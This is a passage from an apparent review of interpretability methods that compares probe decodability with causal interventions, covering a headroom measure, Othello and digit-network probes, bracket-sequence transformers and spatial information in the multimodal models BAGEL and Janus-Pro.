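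A single input does limit what a probe can show. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the simple input is b, there is no headroom for b² and no gain on the measure that Pimentel and colleagues use. In Othello, the "mine" and "yours" probes recover 99% of the headroom between the 61.8% floor and the 100% ceiling.

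But the quotients in the digit networks also score high on this measure. If the floor is the R² of 0.50 from the regression on N, B and D, the probes recover 92% of the headroom, even though the network doesn't use the quotients at that token to produce its output. Garg acknowledges that the measure doesn't test causal use.

Decodability before training doesn't show that a variable is unused, either. The unused quotients can be decoded before training, but so can a², which the a² + b network uses. The Othello comparison is weaker than it looks because probes on an untrained network scored about 35%, well below the 61.8% achievable by guessing without the activations. A properly fitted probe should at least match that guess, so the 35% baseline may understate how much can be decoded from an untrained network.

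The interventions differ most in what they can show. In the digit and Othello experiments, the researchers put a new value into the network and knew in advance what answer it should produce. Researchers who delete a direction have no such prediction, and the result can depend on where they delete it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the probes' directions for depth did not change accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1 point.

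Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need the decoded depth or the decoded distance between brackets in the nesting structure. But in an appendix, they report that removing probe-aligned directions from the second layer's queries and keys reduced the attention weight on the opening bracket by at least 0.78, from a value close to 1. The probes had read the output of the final block. If the conclusion rests on deleting directions there, the deletion came too late to affect the attention that finds the matching bracket. They report no comparison with random directions for the query and key test, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

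A deletion that harms many abilities can be as hard to interpret as one that harms none. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, that have separate pathways for interpreting and generating images. Probes could read spatial information in the pathway for interpreting images, but no deletion there harmed spatial reasoning selectively. The researchers conclude that this pathway doesn't contain the "causal handle". The models may still use the spatial information there, because broad damage doesn't show what each ability needed from the deleted parts.
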